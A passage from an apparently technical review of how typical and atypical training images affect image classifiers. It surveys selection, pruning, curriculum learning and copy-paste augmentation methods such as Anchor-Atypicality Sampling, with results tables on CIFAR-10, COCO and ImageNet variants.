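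The cat photograph from the first section shows why confidence can improve without accuracy improving. The classifier wrongly called it a car, with a probability of 0.87. The simplest form of recalibration divides all the scores by the same number. Dividing them by 2 because the picture looks unusual would lower the probability of car to 0.70 and raise that of cat from 0.13 to 0.27. A person who reviews every answer with a probability below 0.8 would now catch the mistake, but the classifier would still answer "car".

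## Experiments that select training images by typicality

The effect of weighting training images often fades during long training, but Byrd and Lipton found that removing images from the training set has a lasting effect. Training a network on only the typical or only the atypical images therefore shows more directly which kind it learns more from. Which kind that is depends mainly on how many images the network gets. In most of these experiments, though, the test images come from the same source as the training images, so the results are only indirect evidence about generalisation to unusual images.

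### Training on one part of a ranking

Carlini and colleagues ranked the training images of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 by how representative they were, as measured by adversarial distance, the smallest change to the pixels that alters a network's classification. In their first experiment, they trained networks on slices of 5,000 consecutive images from the ranking, about a tenth of each training set, and compared the results from the least to the most representative slice. On MNIST's handwritten digits, the least representative slice gave the highest test accuracy, nearly 99%. On CIFAR-10, the best slice began at the 60th percentile of representativeness, with 77% accuracy. On Fashion-MNIST, the best slice also lay between the two extremes.

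The second experiment used training sets of different sizes, each drawn from one end of the ranking. On MNIST, the least representative images produced the better network at every size. On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, the most representative images were better for small training sets, but the least representative were better above about 10,000 and 20,000 images respectively. Networks trained only on representative images were still very accurate on representative test images. Nearly all the accuracy they lost was on outliers, so training only on typical images seems to widen the typicality gap.

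Carlini and colleagues suggest that results differ between the datasets because the tasks differ in difficulty. Most MNIST digits are so easy that a network learns little from another ordinary one. CIFAR-10 is harder, and 5,000 of its least typical images are too difficult to learn from on their own.

Bad examples could also account for much of the outliers' poor results in small training sets. Many outliers in Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 are ambiguous or misleading, and several have the wrong label. About 10% of the 5,000 least representative images were memorised exceptions, such as the dress-like shirts. When the researchers mislabelled 10% of the images in a slice, accuracy fell by about 10%, whichever slice they used. Carlini and colleagues report that training on outliers alone can give significantly higher accuracy once an automatic filter has removed the erroneous and misleading ones.

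Ranked by adversarial distance, the outliers are images near the decision boundary, so a furry car far from it might not be among them.

### A ranking based on similarity

Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Feature Learning with Emergent Data-Driven Prototypicality*, instead ranked images by their similarity to other images. Their method, HACK, places each image in a disc with hyperbolic geometry, where distances grow rapidly towards the rim. A point at the centre is therefore fairly close to all the others, while a point near the rim is far from almost all of them. HACK spreads a fixed set of points evenly over the disc and assigns one image to each, keeping the total distance between the images' features and their points small. Images that resemble many others end up near the centre. To test this, the researchers replaced 500 digits with versions aligned to the average digit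 of their class, and HACK placed these near the centre.

Guo and colleagues then trained a small CNN on a tenth of MNIST for ten epochs. Training on the most atypical tenth gave an accuracy 16.54 percentage points higher than training on the most typical tenth. This agrees with the MNIST result of Carlini and colleagues, even though the HACK score does not depend on a decision boundary. Even atypical handwritten digits are usually legible, but when Guo and colleagues applied HACK to CIFAR-10, the images nearest the rim included many with no visible object, and a network would probably learn little from those.

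Atypical training images can also make a network easier for an attacker to fool. Guo and colleagues altered the test digits with a standard one-step attack, which shifts the pixels in the direction that increases the loss. Dropping the most atypical 1% of the training images raised accuracy under this attack from 84.72% to 93.42% and left accuracy on unaltered digits unchanged. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) gives a similar theoretical result for networks trained on attacked images. In this model, hard examples lack the one feature that an attack can't easily disturb. Adding more of them to the training set raises accuracy on new hard examples but lowers accuracy on those examples under attack.

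### Choosing which images to label

In active learning, an algorithm picks images from a large unlabelled pool for a person to label. Many algorithms pick the images the current network is least sure about. In *Active Learning on a Budget*, Hacohen, Dekel and Weinshall (2022) argue that this suits large labelling budgets, but that typical images are better for small ones. They score an image's typicality by the density of images around it, estimated from its 20 nearest neighbours.

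Their theory divides the images into an easy region and a hard one. Suppose a share p of all images is easy, and the error in each region falls exponentially as the number of labelled images grows, but more slowly in the hard region by a factor α:

error = p × exp(−m₁) + (1 − p) × exp(−α × m₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of labelled images from the easy and hard regions, in thousands, say. In the researchers' example, p is 0.8 and α is 0.1. After a random sample of size m, labelling more easy images reduces the error at a rate of 0.8 × exp(−0.8m), and labelling more hard images reduces it at a rate of 0.02 × exp(−0.02m). At the start, when m is 0, easy images reduce the error 40 times as fast as hard ones. The two rates are equal when m is about 4.7, and when m is 8, hard images reduce the error 13 times as fast as easy ones.

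The theory assumes that the network learns the two regions independently, and so that labelling typical cars doesn't help it recognise odd ones. The theory therefore can't be used to test whether typical examples help a learner recognise unusual ones later.

The practical method, TypiClust, first trains a network without labels to obtain features. It then groups the images into clusters and picks the most typical image from each of the largest clusters that have no labelled image yet. With ten labelled CIFAR-10 images chosen this way, a training method that also learns from unlabelled images reached 93.2% accuracy, 39.4 points higher than with ten random images. Part of this gain comes from covering more categories, since ten random images include only six or seven of the ten categories on average. But TypiClust also did much better than random selection with the same number of images from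 each category.

Selecting the most typical images without clustering gave much lower accuracy, and the selected images were often near-copies of one another. Choosing a random image or the most atypical image from each cluster also worked less well than choosing the most typical one.

Hacohen and colleagues tested another explanation, that uncertain images would be useful on small budgets too if a barely trained network could identify them reliably. They measured uncertainty with a network trained on all of CIFAR-10, but the most uncertain images were still a poor choice for small budgets. For large budgets, *How to Select Which Active Learning Strategy is Best Suited* (2023) reports that choosing the most atypical image from each cluster beats random selection on CIFAR-10, though it isn't competitive with the best methods.

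### Showing typical images first

Curriculum learning keeps all the images but starts with the easy ones. *A Survey on Curriculum Learning* (2020) describes easy images as "clear, typical, and easily recognizable" and says the method helps, "but not always". In the experiments in *Curriculum Learning by Transfer Learning* (2018), a curriculum always made learning faster but only sometimes improved final accuracy, mainly when the task was hard, the network was small or regularisation was strong.

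*When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, 2020) tested thousands of orderings and included a control in which the training set grew gradually but the images arrived in random order. On standard datasets, random order did at least as well as easy-first or hard-first, so any benefit came from the growing training set and not from the order. Easy-first did help when training time was short or labels were noisy, while hard-first helped in neither case. Like example weighting, a curriculum seems to have most of its effect early in training.

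### Pruning a large training set

Data pruning removes the training images that seem least useful, usually to save computing time. Many methods keep the hardest images. A common difficulty score, EL2N, is the distance between the network's probabilities and the correct answer, written as 1 for the correct category and 0 for the others. The cat photograph that the network took for a car, with probabilities of 0.13 for cat and 0.87 for car, scores 1.23. The correctly classified car scores 0.09. Liu and Han (2026) found in *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?* that the difficult ImageNet pictures EL2N selects also tend to lie farther from the centre of their category.

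In *Lightweight Dataset Pruning without Full Training via Example Difficulty and Prediction Uncertainty*, Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) compared pruning methods on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has the same number of images spread over ten times as many categories. Their method, DUAL, favours difficult images on which the model's predictions vary from epoch to epoch, and it includes more easy images as the selection gets smaller. Training on all the images gave an accuracy of 95.30% on CIFAR-10 and 78.91% on CIFAR-100.

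| Share of images kept | CIFAR-10: random / hardest / DUAL (%) | CIFAR-100: random / hardest / DUAL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 94.39 / 95.44 / 95.51 | 75.15 / 77.13 / 77.86 |
| 50% | 93.20 / 95.19 / 95.23 | 71.68 / 68.98 / 74.66 |
| 30% | 90.47 / 91.62 / 93.04 | 64.86 / 34.59 / 69.25 |
| 20% | 88.28 / 74.70 / 91.42 | 59.23 / 19.52 / 64.76 |
| 10% | 83.74 / 38.74 / 87.09 | 45.09 / 8.89 / 54.54 |

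Training on the hardest images of CIFAR-10 gave higher accuracy than training on random ones until the selection fell to 20% of the dataset, but on CIFAR-100 it was already worse at 50%. Easy images were essential in small selections. At 10% of CIFAR-10, DUAL reached 87.09% accuracy with its extra easy images and 54.95% without them.

Liu and Han found an even sharper drop in accuracy, with the hardest 5% of CIFAR-10 giving 14.98% and the worst of 30 random selections of that size giving 55.52%. At such small sizes, the best methods chose images that matched the overall distribution. One of them, herding, picks images whose average features match the category's average. It led by more than 3 points on Tiny ImageNet with 10% or less of the data. With more than half the data, choosing hard images often worked best, but the choice of method made little difference.

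Liu and Han also counted the time each method spends scoring images. They compared methods at eight time budgets on each of two datasets, and in all 16 cases either random selection or training on all the images for fewer epochs worked best. On ImageNet, with about 18 hours of computing, training on all the images worked best, reaching 66.17% accuracy, compared with 65.83% for random selection balanced across categories and 64.12% for herding. Selecting by typicality or difficulty therefore makes much more sense when labels are expensive than as a way to save computing time.

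### When typical images are the better choice

These results suggest that typical images, chosen for variety, are better when the network will see few images per category, and atypical images when it will see many. Harder tasks and noisier labels raise the number of images needed before atypical ones are worth favouring. Even above that number, the gain over random selection can be small, such as 2 points with half of CIFAR-10.

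Liu and Han found an exception to the rule that hard images work well as training data for easy tasks, as they do on MNIST. The exception was Retinal OCT, a set of 83,000 eye scans in four classes, on which a network trained on all the scans is almost perfect. With 5% of the scans, or about 1,000 per class, random selection came within a point of that accuracy, but the hardest scans gave only 27.65%, little better than guessing. Perhaps so few scans are difficult that the hardest 5% are mostly poor or misleading images.

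The choice of score matters too. In experiments on text, Du, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning*, found that methods meant to pick difficult examples could select drastically different ones. Some picked examples that the model classified correctly and that lay far from the decision boundary. Evidence on label noise is also limited. The review *Data Pruning* (2026) reports that removing suspected label errors improves performance more than removing random examples, but that few studies add wrong labels on purpose to test their methods.

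### Tests on shifted and unusual images

A few researchers have trained networks on selected images and tested them on images that differ from the training images. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) trained networks on the 5,000 easiest, the 5,000 hardest or 5,000 random images of CIFAR-10. They tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a new test set built by repeating the original procedure. They measured effective robustness, which is a network's accuracy on the new set minus the accuracy predicted by a curve fitted to other models' results. The curve predicts about 88% on CIFAR-10.1 for a network that scores 95% on CIFAR-10, and about 66% for one that scores 80%.

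Training on hard images gave the most effective robustness, and training on easy images gave the least. But networks trained on only the hardest images had lower accuracy on CIFAR-10 than those trained on random images. A network can be more robust than its ordinary accuracy predicts and still make more errors on the new images. For example, a network with 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 68% on CIFAR-10.1 would have 2 points of effective robustness but be far less accurate on both sets than the 95% network. Andreassen and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the images during training, but no schedule gave both high robustness and high final accuracy. CIFAR-10.1 is also a mild test, because most of its images are ordinary.

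Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, tested unusual combinations, such as waterbirds on land. They used ten datasets with known shortcuts, such as a background, a colour or another object. Eight of the datasets contain images. The table gives worst-group accuracy for networks trained on 40% of the images. "Hardest" and "easiest" images are ranked by EL2N. "Atypical" and "typical" images are ranked by their distance from the nearest cluster centre, computed from features learned without labels.

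| Dataset (misleading feature) | Random (%) | Hardest / easiest (%) | Atypical / typical (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST (colour) | 62.0 | 87.2 / 0.0 | 83.0 / 0.0 |
| Waterbirds | 58.2 | 74.6 / 30.2 | 50.9 / 37.1 |
| UrbanCars (nearby object) | 52.0 | 54.0 / 49.6 | 42.0 / 44.0 |
| UrbanCars | 44.8 | 52.0 / 15.6 | 43.2 / 26.4 |
| UrbanCars (both) | 16.8 | 23.2 / 7.2 | 11.2 / 9.6 |
| MetaShift | 73.8 | 78.5 / 58.6 | 73.3 / 56.9 |
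| NICO | 44.0 | 44.0 / 32.0 | 44.0 / 36.0 |
| CelebA (gender) | 58.9 | 38.3 / 79.0 | 41.7 / 78.9 |

Training on the hardest images beat training on random ones on six of the eight datasets, but training on the most atypical images did so only on coloured MNIST. A network that relies on the background misclassifies a waterbird on land, so a difficulty score tends to find such exceptions, while distance in feature space often misses them. On UrbanCars with a misleading nearby object, ranking images by distance from their class centre found the exceptions with an average precision of 5.2%, compared with 5.0% for a random ranking. This is a serious problem for selecting images by typicality, because these exceptions are atypical in the sense that matters for the test.

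The pattern was reversed on CelebA, where training on the easiest and most typical images did about 20 points better than training on random ones. Hard images also helped only when the selection exceeded roughly 10% of the data for Waterbirds and 40% for MetaShift. In very small selections, the hardest images gave low accuracy even when Dharmasiri and colleagues balanced the four groups of Waterbirds as far as possible, and random images within each group did better. Leaving out the hardest 3% helped in several of these cases, perhaps because it removed mislabelled images.

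Another approach uses difficulty to decide how many images to keep from each category, then picks them at random. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) keeps a share of each category proportional to its error rate. If two equally large categories have error rates of 10% and 40%, halving the training set means keeping 20% of the first and 80% of the second. After CIFAR-100 was halved in this way, a VGG-19 network classified 45.4% of the images in its worst category correctly, up from 35.8% with all the data, while average accuracy fell by less than 6 points. The method also improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Vysogorets and colleagues conclude that it works partly because images are chosen at random within categories, which again counts against picking individual images for being hard.

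In *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) report the test closest to the atypical images of 2016. They fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a transformer that answers questions about images, on photographs from 100 ImageNet categories. The model first named the object in each training image eight times. An image counted as easy if all eight answers were right, hard if all were wrong and medium otherwise. They trained on equal numbers of each kind, then tested on ordinary ImageNet pictures, ImageNet-R (drawings and other artistic versions of objects) and ImageNet-A (unusual photographs).

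| Model and training images | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet-A (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, before this training | 76.62 | 60.51 | 31.94 |
| Easy | 76.20 | 60.00 | 33.30 |
| Medium | 80.36 | 59.13 | 32.94 |
| Hard | 81.16 | 51.17 | 26.90 |
| Larger model, before this training | 78.26 | 57.32 | 41.13 |
| Easy | 79.22 | 59.37 | 42.16 |
| Medium | 85.52 | 58.67 | 42.49 |
| Hard | 85.34 | 43.25 | 34.93 |

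Hard images raised accuracy on ordinary images by 4.5 and 7.1 points but lowered it on both shifted sets, by as much as 14.07 points. Testing only on ordinary images would have made hard images look like a good choice. Medium images gave nearly all of the gain on ordinary images, with little or no loss on the shifted sets. Lu and colleagues also found that removing the hard images from the full training set improved accuracy on shifted images.

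Their definition of difficulty may explain part of the damage. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the label exactly, so "dog" for a beagle would count as wrong. Some hard images may therefore be ordinary pictures with unexpected or incorrect labels, and training on them could teach the model ImageNet's labelling conventions more than how unusual objects look.

The opposite results on Waterbirds and ImageNet-A make sense if a selected image helps mainly when it resembles the new images in the relevant way. Training on a waterbird on land directly helps a network recognise other waterbirds on land, but training on a photograph that is hard because of its label does little to help it recognise a drawing. The text experiments of Du and colleagues also suggest this. When the test data differed substantially from the training data, selecting examples relevant to a validation set worked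 best, and selecting difficult examples worked well mainly when the selection was large.

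## Adding atypical scenes to the training images

Weighting and selection can only use pictures already in the training set, which may not include unusual scenes such as a giraffe beside a toaster. Researchers can create such scenes by pasting objects into existing photographs or by using an image generator. Gairola and colleagues, who measured how badly recent models handle familiar objects in unusual combinations, did both. Their method, Anchor-Atypicality Sampling (AAS), adds objects that rarely or never appear with a picture's main object, according to the same NPMI scores they used to measure the problem.

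### How Anchor-Atypicality Sampling works

AAS modifies copy-paste augmentation, a common technique in which researchers cut objects out of some pictures, paste them into others and update the labels. Gairola and colleagues started from two versions. Simple Copy-Paste takes the objects from a second training photograph, while X-Paste takes them from a collection of cut-outs, some from photographs and some from an image generator. Both paste objects regardless of which objects the picture already contains.

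In AAS, the category of the largest labelled object in a training picture becomes the anchor, a. The program then draws a category j for each object it will paste, with probability

P(j | a) ∝ exp( β × A(a, j) ), where A(a, j) = ( 1 − NPMI(a, j) ) / 2

The atypicality A runs from 0, for pairs of categories that always appear together in COCO's training photographs, to 1, for pairs that never do. The number β controls how strongly the rule favours unusual partners. At β = 0 every category would be equally likely. The researchers used β = 3.5.

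A partner with an NPMI of 0.4 often appears with the anchor. Its A is 0.3, so its relative odds are exp(3.5 × 0.3), or 2.9. A partner with an NPMI of −0.2 has odds of 8.2. One that never appears with the anchor has odds of 33, so the program pastes it about 12 times as often as the first partner. About 15.5% of COCO's category pairs never occur together in the training photographs, so an average anchor has roughly 12 such partners out of a possible 79. If the other 67 all had an NPMI of zero, those 12 would supply about half of the pasted objects.

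The program scales each cut-out, puts it at a random position and corrects the outlines of any objects it covers. It can add about 20 objects to one picture. Because it compares each new object only with the anchor, two pasted objects may be ones that commonly appear together, such as a knife and fork pasted beside a giraffe.

Gairola and colleagues use AAS only in the last part of training. They take a network trained with Simple Copy-Paste or X-Paste, go back to a copy saved after epoch 8 (epoch 5 for the DINOv3 classifier), and repeat the remaining epochs on a mixture of the COCO photographs and 7,805 generated scenes with unusual combinations. The generated scenes cover 40 of the 80 categories and make up about 6% of the mixture. For DINOv3 they apply the pasting rule to every picture, and for the two detectors they apply it only to the generated scenes. Finally, they average each parameter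 of the new network with the same parameter of the original network at the end of its ordinary training.

### Results for three models

The researchers tested AAS on the Co-DINO detector with the convolutional network ResNet-50, the Grounding DINO detector, and a DINOv3 classifier with all layers fine-tuned. The table gives average precision for the detectors and F1 for DINOv3. The generated scenes are the STRANGE-Bench scenes with zero to four partner objects.

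| Model and training | COCO photographs: typical / atypical / gap | Generated scenes: typical / atypical / gap |
|---|---|---|
| Co-DINO, standard | 53.2 / 44.0 / 9.2 | 88.2 / 81.9 / 6.3 |
| Co-DINO, Mosaic | 46.1 / 39.7 / 6.4 | 72.2 / 68.0 / 4.2 |
| Co-DINO, Simple Copy-Paste | 53.2 / 44.2 / 9.0 | 90.2 / 86.3 / 3.9 |
| Co-DINO, Simple Copy-Paste and AAS | 54.0 / 45.5 / 8.5 | 91.4 / 89.2 / 2.1 |
| Co-DINO, X-Paste | 52.0 / 43.0 / 9.0 | 90.7 / 89.0 / 1.7 |
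| Co-DINO, X-Paste and AAS | 52.1 / 43.3 / 8.8 | 91.7 / 90.7 / 1.0 |
| Grounding DINO, as released | 57.7 / 51.4 / 6.3 | 93.3 / 90.9 / 2.4 |
| Grounding DINO, Simple Copy-Paste | 59.6 / 53.4 / 6.2 | 93.3 / 92.4 / 0.9 |
| Grounding DINO, Simple Copy-Paste and AAS | 59.8 / 53.6 / 6.2 | 94.3 / 93.7 / 0.6 |
| Grounding DINO, X-Paste | 59.7 / 54.1 / 5.6 | 93.9 / 93.6 / 0.3 |
| Grounding DINO, X-Paste and AAS | 59.7 / 53.7 / 6.0 | 95.0 / 94.7 / 0.3 |
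| DINOv3, standard | 79.8 / 74.3 / 5.5 | 89.7 / 67.5 / 22.2 |
| DINOv3, Mosaic | 71.0 / 67.0 / 4.0 | 74.7 / 68.0 / 6.7 |
| DINOv3, Simple Copy-Paste | 78.8 / 75.1 / 3.7 | 91.4 / 87.1 / 4.3 |
| DINOv3, Simple Copy-Paste and AAS | 79.0 / 75.0 / 4.0 | 92.5 / 91.2 / 1.2 |
| DINOv3, X-Paste | 80.2 / 76.1 / 4.1 | 93.8 / 94.4 / −0.7 |
| DINOv3, X-Paste and AAS | 80.6 / 76.8 / 3.9 | 94.6 / 95.5 / −0.8 |

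For the convolutional Co-DINO, adding AAS to Simple Copy-Paste raised the score on atypical photographs by 1.3 points and on typical ones by 0.8. Adding it to X-Paste raised these scores by only 0.3 and 0.1. The atypical score was then 43.3, below the 44.0 of standard training, because X-Paste alone had lowered it. AAS helped more on the generated scenes, where it reduced the gap when added to either method.

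AAS didn't narrow Grounding DINO's gap on photographs. With X-Paste, the gap grew from 5.6 to 6.0 points and the atypical score fell slightly.

DINOv3 had the most striking improvement over standard training. With X-Paste and AAS, its gap fell from 5.5 to 3.9 points on photographs and from 22.2 to −0.8 on generated scenes, where it did slightly better with unusual partners than with usual ones. But ordinary X-Paste had already reduced these gaps to 4.1 and −0.7, so AAS contributed 0.1 points of the 23-point improvement on generated scenes.

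The remaining difference on photographs is too small to distinguish from chance. Across four DINOv3 training runs per method, the average gap was 4.2 points with X-Paste and 4.1 with AAS added. AAS had a small but repeatable benefit in the most extreme generated scenes, where the partners almost never appear with the anchor in COCO. It raised the average score in these scenes from 95.1 to 96.1, with a standard deviation of 0.2 across the AAS runs.

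### Smaller gaps from lower scores

Mosaic, which joins four training pictures into one, produced Co-DINO's smallest gap between typical and atypical scores on photographs, 6.4 points. The gap narrowed because the typical score fell by 7.1 points and the atypical score by only 4.3.

Some of the damage probably comes from the unnatural number of objects in a mosaic. After training on mosaics, DINOv3 scored 57.8 on generated scenes with a single object in a natural setting, compared with 91.3 after standard training. On scenes where the object appeared with four typical partners, it scored 84.2, compared with 88.6 after standard training. It may have learned to predict many categories for every image, including objects that weren't there. Gairola and colleagues count a method as successful only if it raises the atypical score without lowering the typical score or overall accuracy.

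### Pasting alone and pasting by typicality

Even where AAS did better than its starting point, the typicality rule may not be the reason. The last stage of training also adds generated scenes and averages two networks, and averaging can improve accuracy by itself. Isolating the rule's effect would require a run with the same scenes and averaging but with β set to 0. The researchers compared only β values of 2, 3.5 and 5.

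One smaller experiment isolates the typicality rule. Gairola and colleagues froze DINOv3 and trained only a new last layer, using AAS throughout, with no generated scenes and no averaging. Compared with ordinary X-Paste, AAS left the gap on COCO photographs unchanged at 5.9 points and reduced the gap on generated scenes from 8.1 to 6.0. More than half of that reduction came from a 1.3-point fall in the typical score, while the atypical score rose by 0.8. Each figure comes from a single run. This experiment is the closest match to the 2016 one, which also retrained only a last layer, and it gives the typicality rule little support.

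Pasting itself made a much larger difference. In the same experiment, X-Paste reduced the gap on generated scenes from 23.9 points to 8.1. Gairola and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary pasting disrupts the natural pattern of which objects appear together, although they argue that it preserves this pattern. X-Paste chooses categories without regard to the anchor, so it is as likely to paste a toaster beside a giraffe as it is to paste a zebra there. This random choice already breaks the link between an object and its usual neighbours, so a rule that favours unusual neighbours adds little.

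The researchers also tried the opposite approach of removing an object's neighbours. In the 35,858 COCO photographs with exactly two categories, they kept one as the anchor, erased the other and filled the hole with plausible background. After training on these pictures, DINOv3's gap on generated scenes fell only from 20.0 to 18.2 points, and its gap on photographs rose from 4.8 to 5.2. Seeing an object alone evidently doesn't prepare a network to recognise it among unusual neighbours, so the training images need to show it with varied ones.

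This result is consistent with the shortcut explanation of the typicality gap, since varied neighbours make an object's usual neighbours a less reliable clue to its identity. It is also consistent with the simpler explanation that the training set lacked unusual combinations, which pasting supplies. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a test on combinations that never occurred in training, even as pasted objects.

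### Generated scenes and real photographs

The last stage of AAS trains on scenes from the same pipeline as the benchmark, so some of the gain on the benchmark could come from learning features specific to that generator. Gairola and colleagues checked for this in several ways.

- **Other categories.** They picked out the 3,234 benchmark scenes in which no category had appeared in the generated training scenes. Adding AAS to X-Paste still raised Co-DINO's score on atypical scenes from 89.1 to 90.8, and DINOv3's from 94.6 to 95.5. The network could still have seen these categories as pasted cut-outs.
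- **Another source of typicality scores.** They repeated the training with NPMI from the Objects365 collection instead of COCO, and no score changed by more than 0.3 points. The two sources approve mostly the same training pairs, however, with 542 in common out of about 600.
- **Another generator.** They redrew 999 scenes with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium instead of the Large version. With three partners, Co-DINO's gap was 2.8 points after X-Paste and 1.8 with AAS added. Only 67 typical and 67 atypical scenes of this size survived the quality checks. The Medium version is also a close relative of the Large one, and X-Paste's cut-outs came partly from it.

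Simple Copy-Paste provides stronger evidence because it uses no generated images, yet it reduced DINOv3's gap on generated scenes from 22.2 to 4.3 points. Most of the improvement on the benchmark therefore can't be due to familiarity with the generator's style.

The COCO test has few atypical photographs, but the researchers also tested the networks on 3,834 from Objects365, using NPMI from that collection to choose typical and atypical partners. The method that had eliminated DINOv3's gap on generated scenes hardly changed it on this larger set of photographs. The gap was 7.9 points after standard training, 7.8 after X-Paste and 7.7 with AAS added, and the atypical score rose only from 32.2 to 32.3. Co-DINO did a little better, as adding AAS to Simple Copy-Paste raised its atypical score from 31.1 to 32.1, but its typical score rose almost as much.

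The difference probably arises because the two kinds of picture are hard for different reasons. The captions for the generated scenes specify uncluttered pictures with every object fully visible, and all the partners in an atypical scene are meant to be unusual. Unusual combinations of objects are then nearly the only difficulty, and pasting trains the network to handle them. A photograph needs only one unusual partner to count as atypical, and its objects may also be small, blurred or partly hidden, which pasting does little to address.

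### Changing the background, position and size

In COCO, a network should name every object, so a pasted giraffe adds one more correct answer. Pasting is riskier for ordinary image classifiers, which must give one answer per picture, because pasting a dog into a photograph of a car leaves two objects and one label. In *ForAug*, Nauen, Moser and colleagues (2025) tried plain copy-paste on ImageNet with a small transformer and got an accuracy of 31.3%.

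The method avoids this by emptying the backgrounds first. A segmentation model cuts the labelled object out of each training photograph, and a second model fills the gap with plausible background. During training, each object is pasted onto a randomly chosen empty background, in a random position and at a size based on the two original photographs. These composites are mixed with unaltered photographs. Using emptied backgrounds raised the small transformer's accuracy by 25.7 points, and mixing in unaltered photographs raised it by another 12.5. The full method reached 81.4%, compared with 79.1% without pasting. Backgrounds from all categories worked better than backgrounds from the object's own category, so the surroundings did not need to be plausible.

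This approach can create atypical images that AAS doesn't aim at, with objects against strange backgrounds or in unusual positions or sizes. It also has better results on real pictures. A medium-sized transformer gained 3.5 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs and 16.0 on the unusual ones of ImageNet-A. Convolutional networks gained less, with ResNet-50 improving by 0.5 points on ordinary photographs and 3.2 on the artistic pictures of ImageNet-R. Nauen and colleagues also found that ResNet-50's drop in accuracy when an object is away from the centre shrank from 24.0% to 16.4%. The figures are averages of three runs. One small transformer that already trained with strong augmentation did slightly worse on several of the shifted test sets, so the benefit depends on the rest of the training.

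### New versions of difficult images

Another approach is to make variants of the training images on which the network performs poorly. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?*, train a network for a few epochs, divide the images into two groups according to its outputs, and pick the group with the higher average loss, typically 30–40% of the training set. They add random noise to each of these images and use a generator to remove it, which gives a picture with the same main content but different details.

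Repeating an image has the same effect on the loss as raising its weight, so their comparison with repeated images is also relevant to example weighting. On CIFAR-10, repeating the difficult images worked best with two copies, and more copies reduced accuracy. With generated variants, accuracy kept improving up to five versions of each image. Nguyen and colleagues explain in theoretical terms that each copy repeats the image's accidental details as well as its useful features, so k copies push the network k times as hard to memorise both. Variants share the useful features but have different accidental details.

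Making variants of only the difficult images gave better accuracy than making variants of all of them, and the best gain on Tiny ImageNet was 2.8 points. When the generator started from pure noise and a category name instead of a real image, the network performed worse than it did with no extra pictures. These tests used ordinary test images, so they don't show whether accuracy on atypical images improved. Since each variant stays close to its original, the method can add examples of rare kinds of image that are already in the training set, but it can't supply kinds that are missing.

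*Improving the Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data with Deliberate Practice* (2025) describes a related method that generates new challenging pictures during training. The method achieved better accuracy on ImageNet than earlier methods, with far less generated data. However, the selection experiments showed that being challenging is not the same as being atypical.

### What image generators leave out

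An image generator given only a category name tends to draw typical examples. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) used 13 generators released between 2022 and 2025 to make training sets of 100,000 pictures in 200 ImageNet categories. They trained a ResNet-50 on each set and tested it on real photographs. Newer generators drew more realistic pictures and followed instructions better, but the classifiers trained on their pictures were less accurate.

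To find out why, Adamkiewicz and colleagues measured coverage, the share of real photographs that have at least one generated picture nearby in feature space. The newer generators mostly produced a narrow range of attractive pictures, leaving much of the variety in real photographs uncovered. Detailed captions improved the classifiers' accuracy, but these captions came from real training photographs, which someone relying entirely on generated data wouldn't have. Textures also degraded more than overall shapes, which is a particular problem for CNNs because they rely heavily on texture.

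These classifiers trained only on generated pictures, whereas AAS adds a few thousand generated pictures to over 100,000 photographs, so its losses may be smaller. But the study shows why simply asking a generator for more cars is a poor way to help with unusual ones. The request has to specify what is unusual, as the scene descriptions in AAS do by listing the objects.

Other studies have generated training images for narrower purposes. *Few-Shot Synthetic Data Generation with Diffusion Models for Downstream Vision Tasks* (2026) adapts an image generator to a few examples of a rare category, then uses it to produce more examples. This addresses rare categories rather than unusual members of common ones. *CAD-Free Learning of Spacecraft Pose Estimators via NeRF-Based Augmentations* (2026) addresses unusual viewpoints. It builds a three-dimensional model of a spacecraft from a small set of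 photographs, then renders it from new angles and with altered surfaces. Altering the surfaces improved accuracy on images from a different source, but the task was to estimate the spacecraft's position and orientation rather than to classify it.

None of these methods is designed to create the kinds of objects that made up most of the 2016 test, such as furry cars and bizarrely shaped sofas. Pasting moves an object without changing it, and faithful variants keep its main features. A generator could produce such objects from captions, much as Sivakumar and colleagues altered the appearance of dragonflies to test classifiers. Someone would then have to check that a shoe-shaped car, for example, still counts as a car, because a wrong label would train the network to make the mistake that the image was meant to prevent.
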